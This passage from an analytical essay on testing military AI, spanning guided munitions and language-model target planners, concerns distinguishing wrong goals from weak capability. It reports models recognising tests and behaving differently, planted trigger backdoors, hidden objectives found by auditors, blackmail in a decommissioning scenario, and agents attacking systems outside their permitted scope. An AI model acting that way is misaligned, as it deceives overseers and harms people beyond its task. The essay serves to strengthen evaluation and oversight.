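An agent can also interpret an order correctly but fail to carry it out. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones receive false data about a target. When the commander tells them to disregard it, one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The interpretive alignment score stays above 0.9 throughout, and other scores trigger the alarm. An interpretation score can therefore help testers find out why an agent went wrong, but they still have to score the agent's actions.

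### Objections to the metric

Someone has to write down the intended objective. This is easy for the munition but much harder for an agent that coordinates a campaign, because commanders may disagree about when it should change its priorities. Browne and Bailey accept that judging alignment is partly normative. Vague instructions can also make an agent appear to have the wrong goal. In the experiments by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5-mini did not fully keep to its goal until the instructions were explicit that the budget included stocks it already held. If the rate is low, testers should therefore check the instructions as well as the agent.

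*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either behaviour or internal states. This is a serious problem for a general measure of goal-directedness, but less so for the goal-agreement rate. That rate compares the vehicle the munition attacked with the one the commander designated, and makes no claim about whether the munition has a goal. Choosing the cases, the weights and the rule about competence still requires human judgement, so testers should publish all three.

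With any set of separating cases, a good result is evidence only against the objectives the testers listed. An accurate summary therefore names those objectives, as in "G = 1 against emitter, largest vehicle and reported position", instead of reporting only "G = 1".

Once a programme makes the rate a condition for fielding, developers have a reason to raise it by any available means. Everitt and colleagues propose a measure and warn that developers could train directly for it. If testers keep some separating cases from the developers, they can compare the rate on those cases with the rate on the cases developers have seen. If a munition scores 1 on the seen cases and 0.7 on the new ones, the lower figure is the better estimate.

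Developers could also try to shrink the denominator. If C's manufacturer persuaded the programme that strong signals disrupt the seeker and that those 38 cases were therefore beyond C's ability, C's rate would rise from 0.6 to 1. Testers should therefore set the rule for judging competence before the test and report how many cases it excluded. Here, the retrained copy would show that the manufacturer's claim was false, because it would pick out the designated vehicle in all 38 recordings.

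### Validating the metric on known wrong goals

Before relying on the goal-agreement rate, testers should check that it works on systems whose objectives are known. Engineers have long done something similar with ordinary faults, deliberately putting one into a system to see whether their tests find it.

For the munition, developers could train several versions from the same starting network. They would reward some for attacking the designated vehicle, others for attacking emitters or the largest vehicle, and a few for a mixture like C's. They would also fit a poor seeker to some of the versions with the right objective. After checking in separate trials that each version had learned what they intended, they would give all the versions to testers who did not know which was which.

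The metric should give high scores to versions with the right objective and low scores to those with a wrong one, regardless of how good their seekers are. It should also predict how often each version attacks the wrong vehicle on new sorties in field conditions. A handful of versions is enough for a first check. If testers know that three of six versions have the right objective, they have a 1 in 20 chance of sorting all six correctly by guessing. If five of ten do, the chance is 1 in 252.

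At least one version should have an objective that is not on the testers' list, to show how easily the tests can miss such an objective. Even then, deliberately planted goals may be easier to find than accidental ones. Arike and colleagues gave their models goals through written instructions, and they caution that goals acquired in training may behave differently. Rewarding a munition for attacking emitters will probably make it do so consistently, like B. An accidental objective may affect behaviour only under certain conditions, as in C, so the validation should include several mixtures with different triggers, some of them rare.

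## When behaviour under test is a poor guide

A system could also follow the commander's intent whenever it classifies a situation as a test, and pursue something else the rest of the time. "Do what the commander wants during tests" is then a substitute objective, like "attack the emitter". Only cases that the system does not recognise as tests can separate this objective from the intended one, so a programme that ran only recognisable tests could not tell them apart, however many scenarios it used.

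### Munitions and planners

The munition's network turns camera images and radar signals into steering commands, and it has no way to represent the fact that someone is testing it. The munition may still behave differently on a test range because the range looks different from a battlefield. That difference comes from an ordinary substitute objective, tied to a feature such as terrain or fresh paint. Testers can list such features and vary them.

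A general language model has learned from vast amounts of text, some of it about exercises, software tests and AI safety research. CNAS writes that such models can be aware of objectives and deception in a way that narrower systems cannot. Suppose the command post that launches the munition uses one as a planner, to read orders and intelligence reports and propose which vehicle to designate. The planner can recognise that a scenario resembles a test, and that may affect what it proposes.

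One weapon system can contain both a planner that is a general language model and a munition that runs narrower software. If the planner proposes the wrong vehicle as a target, the commander approves it and the munition destroys it, the munition has worked correctly and the fault is in the planner. Testers therefore need to know which components are general language models before they decide how far to trust test results.

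Planted triggers can affect either kind of network. CNAS describes language models that Anthropic, an AI company, trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Someone who tampered with the munition's training could similarly make it attack emitters only when it was away from the test range. It would need to recognise the terrain, but not understand the purpose of the test.

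### Evaluation awareness since 2025

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated such awareness more than 80% of the time in some of Anthropic's 2025 tests for misaligned behaviour, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

Anthropic checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then misbehaved more in some cases, but remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Awareness therefore explained only part of its improvement over those models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly reports that covert misbehaviour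 increased when researchers removed reasoning about being in a test.

Newer models show the same awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by Apollo in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports even more signs of awareness in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (reviewed in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

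Anthropic's latest measurement is based on the network's internal activity instead of what the model writes. An investigator examines each test transcript with interpretability tools, which read that activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more.

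| Model | Share with signs of awareness | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Under 10% | Indications during some misalignment tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 80% | Indications during some misalignment tests |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% to 50.6% | Written reasoning in Apollo's tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | Written reasoning in replayed office tasks |
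| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Internal readings in Anthropic's audits |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal readings in Anthropic's audits |

The figures can be compared only within one type of evidence. Mythos 5.2's score requires awareness to be linked to a choice, but a model may show awareness without any effect on its behaviour, so Mythos 5.2 is not necessarily less aware than Sonnet 4.5.

A weapons tester needs to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers a rough estimate for a related model. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when an opening sentence identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.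 For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who always announced the test would therefore have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without the announcement. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one artificial task.

### A goal-agreement rate under observed conditions

For the planner, the goal-agreement rate (the share of manageable separating cases in which it acts on the intended objective) is an average over cases that it takes for tests and cases that it does not:

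measured rate = r × rate in recognised cases + (1 − r) × rate in the others

Here r is the share of cases that the planner recognises as tests. Suppose it faces 100 separating cases and recognises 50 of them as tests. It proposes the intended vehicle in all 50 of those and in 30 of the others. The measured rate is 0.80, but the rate would be 0.60 in a war that it never mistook for a test. If a later version recognises 90 cases and otherwise behaves the same way, its measured rate rises to 0.96 even though its objective has not improved.

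A tester who knows r can work out how bad the unrecognised cases might be. The rate in recognised cases cannot exceed 1, so:

rate in the others ≥ (measured rate − r) / (1 − r)

| Share of cases recognised as tests | Lowest possible rate in the others, if the measured rate is 0.96 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 96% or more | 0 |

These figures leave out sampling error. They show that moderate awareness of being tested does not ruin a test. If the planner recognises half the cases as tests and still scores 0.96 overall, it must be acting on the intended objective in most of the others. If it recognises 96% of them, it could get the same score without ever acting on that objective when it thinks the situation is real.

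Finding r is difficult because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Discarding every case with a written sign of awareness helps, but the model may still have recognised some of the remaining cases. Announcing the test in half the runs gives another estimate of the effect, though that estimate will probably be too small. If Fable 5.2 had recognised 30% of its unannounced runs as tests, and behaved in those as it did in the announced ones, it would have behaved properly in about 54% of the remaining unannounced runs, not 66%.

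Awareness can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. For a planner, mistaking a real order for an exercise is more dangerous. Militaries design exercises to resemble war, so a planner could make this mistake and propose a strike that it would otherwise have questioned. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated, then acted outside their permitted scope.

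Testers can reduce r by making tests more realistic. Anthropic tried two methods on ten models, rewriting implausible scenarios by hand and using a classifier to judge how realistic the tests were. Both lowered the rate of awareness. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its staff's use of a coding agent, kept the earlier conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next turn with simulated tools. When another model had to choose which of two transcripts was real, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

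A military could replay recorded message traffic to the planner in the same way, changing only what is needed to make the intended objective conflict with a substitute. CNAS similarly recommends test environments that closely copy national security systems. However, models can still recognise realistic tests. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

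Evaluation invariance, Cheema's term for behaving the same way whether or not a system believes it is being tested, is a better goal than keeping the system unaware of the test. If the planner's rate is 0.96 in both announced and realistic unannounced cases, it matters much less whether the planner knows it is being tested. The test report should give both rates and the share of unannounced cases in which the planner showed signs of knowing. For the munition, the report needs only one rate, though the test conditions still have to match those in the field.

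### Recording what a system perceives, infers and decides

Evidence from inside a system can reduce reliance on behaviour. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its methods for running tests, which means recording what a system perceives, infers and decides, as well as what it does. The table shows what the recordings would contain in a separating sortie where vehicle 1 is designated but silent and vehicle 2 is transmitting. B's fault may lie either in its rule for attacking or in the label its seeker assigns.

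| Recording | Version A | Version B, faulty rule | Version B, faulty label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives | Only vehicle 2 is transmitting | Only vehicle 2 is transmitting | Only vehicle 2 is transmitting |
| Infers | Vehicle 1 is designated | Vehicle 1 is designated | Vehicle 2 is designated |
| Decides | Attack vehicle 1 | Attack vehicle 2 | Attack vehicle 2 |

The two kinds of B look identical from outside, but the recordings show which part to repair. Recordings would be much less useful in the original 300 sorties, where one vehicle was both designated and transmitting, because all three munitions would perceive a transmitting vehicle, infer that it was the designated one and decide to attack it.

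But testers can learn more from those recordings by editing them. If they remove the radar signal from each recording of an attack and play the edited version back to the munition's policy, A will still steer towards the designated vehicle, while B will have nothing to attack. Testers could find B's dependence on the signal this way without another flight, but would then need to confirm it on the range, because an edited recording may differ from anything a real sensor would produce.

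The method works best when the system has separate parts with clear outputs. If one network maps sensor data directly to steering commands, there may be no "infers" row to record. Researchers can try to reconstruct one from the network's internal activity, but such reconstructions can mislead, as they did with the coin-collecting agent. Testers should treat them as hypotheses to check with separating cases.

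The guidebook and the department's manual for testing AI-enabled systems offer the least guidance on the planner, which is the component that can recognise a test. The guidebook excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, so it does not cover a planner that only advises a commander. The manual excludes generative AI.

A planner's written reasoning is the nearest equivalent to cognitive instrumentation, since it may show what the planner has noticed and why it prefers one vehicle. The record is incomplete, however, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. CNAS warns that if government buyers punish bad reasoning wherever they find it, developers may train models to stop writing it down without correcting the behaviour. Testers should use the reasoning to look for faults, but a programme should not require clean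 reasoning for a pass.

### Audits for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a wrong objective deliberately hidden in a language model. They taught the model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, the separate models that developers use to score answers in training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws. It went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

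Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its parameters and training data all found the objective. They searched the training data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

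The contrast suggests that access matters, but four teams are far too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in four attempts runs from about 19% to 99%. Anthropic researchers later gave the task to AI agents, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

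*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, extends the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, and models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Tools for reading a network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only exchanged messages with the model. Access to the internals therefore does not guarantee success, and auditors must also be able to use what they find.

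Most of this applies to the planner too, if the contract gives auditors enough access. For the munition, searching the training data is probably the most useful method, and testers need to do it anyway to list candidate substitutes. Testers could also give the auditors the munitions with known objectives that they use to validate the goal-agreement rate, and measure how often the auditors miss a wrong objective.

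But auditors cannot question the munition or provoke it into a revealing reply, and its internal features may not correspond to anything people have words for. The objective in the Marks experiment also affected many ordinary conversations, whereas B's is visible only when the emitter and the designated vehicle are different. The teams in that experiment had reason to expect a fault, but auditors of a real weapon do not know whether it has one. Practice audits should therefore include some munitions with the right objective, to measure how often auditors report a fault that is not there.

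### The dispute over contrived tests

Critics argue that artificial tests exaggerate the danger. In June 2025, Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be decommissioned and that an executive was having an affair. Models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called such scenarios unrealistic, which CNAS considers a reasonable criticism. The researchers accepted that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many cues for misbehaviour. CNAS also notes that severe misalignment had so far been more common in experiments than in use.

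CNAS answers that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits the assurance a developer can give about less contrived ones. It adds that some deception occurs in realistic conditions. For example, in conversations representative of real use, GPT-5's reasoning showed that it sometimes knowingly invented facts and citations.

Newer evidence supports parts of both positions. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one in 1,600 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity tests. When the instructions did not mention internet access, it attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The two studies measured different behaviour, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, serious misbehaviour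 was much rarer in ordinary work and under clear rules.

On the other hand, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI systems, asked only to complete a cybersecurity test, attacked real targets outside it. These incidents happened during testing, not in ordinary use. After such incidents were disclosed, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The gap between experiments and the real world has narrowed since CNAS wrote in March.

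People also disagree about how to interpret good results. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* that the sudden fall to zero is alarming, because Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any number as bad news. Mowshowitz replied that he would have welcomed a fall of roughly 50% to 75%.

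Bayes' rule shows that each side is partly right. Suppose a tester initially gives a 50% chance that a model misbehaves even in recognisable tests, 40% that it behaves well everywhere and 10% that it behaves well only in tests. A long run of clean results rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two at 80% and 20%. The model is now both more likely to be safe, as King's objection implies, and more likely to be one that tests cannot expose. The clean results have not changed the 4-to-1 odds between those two possibilities, just as 300 sorties without a separating case did not change the odds between versions A and B.

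For the munition, the only objection to contrived tests is that the arrangements they use may be rare in the field. A silent designated vehicle beside a transmitting truck may be unusual, but B attacks the truck whether a tester or an enemy put it there, so testers can weight the result by how often the arrangement occurs in the field. Weighting is not enough for the planner, because staging the scene may itself change what the planner proposes.

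## Using evidence about goals in the decision to field

Richard and colleagues describe a chain in which testers produce data, evaluators judge the data against criteria, and a separate authority decides whether the weapon enters service, weighing that judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. The authority can work from an assurance case, which sets out claims about the weapon, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Richard and colleagues worry most about the arguments, because even a large number of test results may not support the claim they accompany.

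A case that makes only the claim that the munition is "fit for use" could cite 300 sorties without a wrong attack. A busy reader would probably accept that case as readily for version B as for version A.

### Two claims for the munition

This mistake is easier to see when the case makes one top claim about capability and another about the goal. The table shows a draft of both parts of the case for version A, assuming testers have flown both the original 300 sorties and the 100 separating ones.

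| | Capability | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Over open desert in daylight, the munition finds and hits the target it is pursuing on at least 90% of sorties | In the same conditions, it attacks the designated vehicle or holds fire, even if that vehicle lacks features it always had in training |
| Evidence | 285 hits in 300 sorties | It attacked the designated vehicle in all 95 separating cases it could handle |
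| Argument | Test conditions match the claim, nobody has retrained the munition since, and 285 hits in 300 put the true rate above about 92% | Training records show that the designated vehicle always had the only active radar, the test cases moved the radar to another vehicle, and a retrained copy could tell the vehicles apart |
| Remaining doubt | Dust, rain and jamming | Up to about 3% wrong attacks in such cases, three other features that nobody has tested, and objectives that nobody has listed |

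The capability claim refers to "the target it is pursuing" because 300 ordinary sorties cannot support a more specific claim. A reviewer can check whether the same evidence could also support the goal claim by asking whether a munition with a substitute objective would have produced the same results. Version B would have, so everything in the capability column is as true of B as of A. In the goal column, B's result would be 0 of 95.

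A separating sortie also tests capability, because the munition still has to fly, search and hit something. If the programme had made 100 of its original 300 sorties separating cases, it could have gathered evidence for both claims without extra flights.

The draft also shows that the goal claim is too broad. The 95 cases tested only the radar, not the vehicle's size, its place on a road or its reported position. The programme can narrow the claim to transmitters or fly more sorties. If it flew 59 sorties against other vehicles with all three features and the munition made no wrong attack, the upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks in those cases would be about 5%.

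### Whether goals need a claim of their own

Some assurance specialists would fit all this into one claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for the Department of Defense whose top-level claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Most of the authors worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They want programmes to reuse existing safety, security and ethics documents as evidence, which avoids duplicate testing and gets useful systems to users sooner.

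There is a good case for testing for goal failure under existing requirements. The phrase "intended outcomes" already excludes attacks on the wrong vehicle, and existing test teams know how to fly and score sorties that separate goal failure from capability failure. A new requirement could also add another checklist and another office to run it. Kapusta and colleagues warn that separate reviews miss faults that fall across more than one review. In their example, a safety board approves a robot's mechanical reliability without considering that someone could trick its vision system into an unsafe manoeuvre.

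CNAS takes the opposite view and wants those who acquire, test and deploy AI systems to treat alignment as a problem related to reliability but separate from it. The idea that AI needs different testing is older. A national commission on AI wrote in 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed", a line quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023).

For the munition, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Existing methods can expose B, but under a single broad claim nobody has to use them for that. Kapusta and colleagues' framework could include the capability and goal claims as two branches under its top-level claim, and one team could run a single test programme for both. The case for distinct methods is stronger for the planner, the language model that proposes targets, because it may recognise tests and its behaviour may change as it accumulates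 memory.

### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about how AI agents will behave in command and control, but they think four narrower kinds of claim are possible if the methods mature. Their study excludes conventional machine learning, so these claims apply directly to the planner and only by analogy to the munition.

A programme can limit its claim to a bounded mission. It declares the role and conditions in which it trusts the system, then samples test cases from within them. Developers of automated cars do this for weather, road type and speed. War is harder to describe in advance, and an enemy has good reason to push a system outside the declared conditions. For the planner, the claim might cover proposing targets from a list that an officer has already approved, in one theatre, with no authority to send orders.

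Evaluators must also be able to recognise a bad course of action even when its final result looks acceptable. The planner might propose the right vehicle after consulting a database it had no permission to use, or after sending a message that nobody can retract. Evaluators therefore have to score the steps as well as the answer. Language models can help judge the steps, but Richard and colleagues cite work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend these judges for exploration and for sorting cases, but advise against using them to certify systems.

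A programme can also claim that software checks the most dangerous actions against written rules before they happen, or that variation between runs stays within a declared range. Testers can measure this variation with repeated runs, but they should report it separately for each kind of situation, because the planner's proposals can vary wildly in one kind even when the average variation is low.

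### Expiry dates for evidence

Evidence can go out of date without anyone changing the software. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield and hands it from one watch officer to the next, without marking which parts are observations and which are its own inferences. After some weeks, the agent is acting on a memory that did not exist when testers examined the agent, but nothing prompts a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was tested, but the agent could then no longer do what the officers wanted it for.

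One proposal is for the authority to keep renewing its decision to field a weapon. Each piece of evidence would expire under set conditions, and a named owner would take responsibility for the remaining doubt. The proposal borrows from nuclear and aviation regulators, which offer models for reopening approval when a system's behaviour changes, and from the US regulator of medical devices, which lets manufacturers obtain approval in advance for a limited range of modifications. Nobody has yet established how large a change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a retest.

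The munition's policy is fixed, so the evidence about it should expire when particular events occur. Retraining invalidates both the capability claim and the goal claim, and a new theatre may invalidate either. The enemy can also make the goal evidence insufficient by using more decoys, which makes separating cases more common. If the munition attacks wrongly in at most 3.1% of separating cases, and such cases arise on 20% of sorties, the upper bound on wrong attacks in the field is 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.031, or about 0.6% of sorties. If the authority accepted no more than 1%, the evidence would be sufficient until separating cases reached about 34% of sorties. An intelligence officer could be responsible for tracking the share of sorties with separating cases and reporting when it changes.

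Replacing one component can invalidate evidence about the whole system. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. Claims about the command post should therefore be reexamined when it gets a new planner, even if the planner has passed its own tests.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

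More training of the same kind and better sensors are sensible remedies for a capability failure. A goal failure needs different training data, a different objective or a narrower mission. The table compares remedies for version B, using average results over 1,000 requests for an attack in the field.

| Remedy | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 190 | 50 |
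| Better seeker | 792 | 198 | 10 |
| Retraining on separating cases with a sound score | 950 | 0 | 50 |
| Narrower mission | 760 | 10 | 230 |
| Runtime monitor | 684 | 76 | 240 |

Retraining is the best remedy here, provided the developers first correct any fault in the score. Testers then have to repeat the tests that distinguish capability failure from goal failure, using new cases.

The narrower mission does not change B's objective. A reconnaissance drone checks the area, and the commander launches B only if the designated vehicle appears to be the sole emitter. In the table, this check is assumed to catch 95% of separating cases and never raise a false alarm. The check prevents nearly all the wrong attacks without preventing any correct ones, because B would not have hit the designated vehicle on the cancelled sorties. The commander needs another weapon for the 190 targets on those sorties.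 The remedy works only because testers have identified the substitute objective. Someone who knew only that B sometimes hit the wrong vehicle would not know what the drone should look for.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance pairs a complex system with a simple monitor that overrides the system when it is about to break a rule and forces it into a safe state. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems includes runtime assurance among its methods for planning and running tests. The monitor can be ordinary software with explicit rules, so engineers can verify it with the usual methods without understanding the trained network it can override.

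Suppose a monitor on the munition aborts any dive that would end more than 500 metres from the designated vehicle's last reported position. If, as assumed in the table, the wrong emitter is outside this circle in 60% of separating cases and the designated vehicle has driven out of it on 10% of sorties, the monitor reduces wrong attacks from 190 to 76 but also prevents 76 correct ones. It would also stop version A if a guidance fault sent it towards a village two kilometres away. The monitor limits harm from both kinds of failure because it checks only where the munition is going, whatever the reason.

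It cannot stop the remaining 76 wrong attacks, because the emitter is inside the circle. Engineers can write simple rules for distances, altitudes, times and no-strike zones, but a rule that identifies the vehicle the commander designated is much harder to write. If it were easy, the munition would have little need for a trained network to find the vehicle.

The planner has the same difficulty. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that read each action a model proposes and block forbidden ones before they take effect. In one design, engineers prove properties of a written policy before deployment, and the running system only has to compare each action with that policy. This method suits a rule that no strike order may leave the command post without an officer's authorisation, but an instruction such as "Follow the commander's intent" is too vague to prove anything about.

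Monitors need their own tests. CNAS recommends exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, in which a red team gets the model's permissions and looks for ways to cause harm without being caught. For the munition, testers could install the monitor on version B and count the wrong attacks it fails to stop. They should also log every override once the munition is in service, since repeatedly stopping dives towards transmitters may conceal a wrong objective.

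### The case for speed

In a January memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, says it must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". It expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and the side that learns faster to win. It therefore wants units to try systems early, return feedback within days and update the systems faster than an enemy can adapt. It also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers" and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

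Delay has drawbacks. Troops who wait for a better-tested weapon fight with what they have, and some faults appear only in use. But the strategy applies the same judgement to agents that help to plan strikes as to office software for three million people, where an imperfectly aligned assistant may do little damage. It also never defines alignment. CNAS notes that a glossary from the Pentagon's AI office defines the word in terms of human preferences and values, which is not quite the same as whether a weapon pursues its assigned objective.

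The argument from learning is much stronger for capability failures than for goal failures. A crew notices when a munition crashes, but when B destroys the wrong vehicle, its own record looks like a success, and in combat there may be no range cameras to correct it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the retired general Jack Shanahan, the department's first AI chief, gave a related warning that racing to field AI means discovering on the battlefield that it does not work as intended, against an adversary trying to counter it.

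Basic tests for a wrong goal also take little time. At ten a day, 59 separating sorties take less than a week, and B would almost certainly fail on the first day. Testing is harder to fit into a fast schedule when the programme must show that wrong attacks are extremely rare, or when the planner's underlying model changes every few months. If a new model must be in service within 30 days, the programme needs separating cases that it can rerun automatically in that time.

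Staffing may be as large an obstacle as policy. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's operational test office is losing many of its most experienced civilian testers and contractors.

### Ten projects

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a rare look at how the department applies its principles for responsible AI, including in ten selected projects. The projects' uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents, and one official answered for each project. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's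 responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

These answers support only limited conclusions. The six who had identified risks may have been more careful than the four who had not. The tenets come from a 2021 memo that lacks the force of a department instruction, and some projects were at an early stage. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, so the results cannot show any effect of the January strategy. GAO also cautioned against generalising from ten cases; the department had reported 378.

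The answers about monitoring matter most for evidence that expires, because without continuous monitoring there is no dependable way to notice that an expiry condition has been met. Seven officials expected continuous monitoring. None of the reported answers shows whether a project had tested for a wrong objective.

### What testers may ask for in contracts

If the manufacturer owns the training records, a tester who needs them has little leverage after the contract is signed. The munition programme could ask for access to them before signing.

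| Contract term | Use in testing |
|---|---|
| Training records and the scoring rule | Listing substitute objectives and finding faults in the score |
| A copy of the policy that testers may retrain | Deciding which separating cases the munition could handle |
| A simulator in which any vehicle can transmit or stay silent | Running many separating cases cheaply |
| A list of the components that use AI | Finding parts, such as a language model, that need different tests |
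| Notice of every retraining or change of model | Knowing when evidence has expired |
| Test cases that the developer may not see | Checking that the munition has not just learned the test |

Several of these have official or expert support. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends contract terms requiring developers to disclose their design methods and which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI". The January strategy tells programme managers to require open interfaces, documented well enough for outsiders to connect new components without the main contractor's help. Testers could use the same interfaces to record the seeker's labels and the policy's decisions.

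Manufacturers will resist handing over training data they regard as trade secrets. CNAS suggests cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove facts about its training without revealing the data, but it acknowledges that adapting them to protect intellectual property is complicated. A simpler compromise would be to let cleared testers inspect the records at the manufacturer's site.

Testers also have to be involved before the programme writes the contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that policies for most weapons spending mostly did not reflect leading companies' practice of involving testers early. It recommended that testers help shape acquisition strategies, including access to digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system). The department agreed and planned to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026, but revising its acquisition policies may take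 until January 2028. Until then, a munition programme may sign its contract before any tester has asked for the training records.
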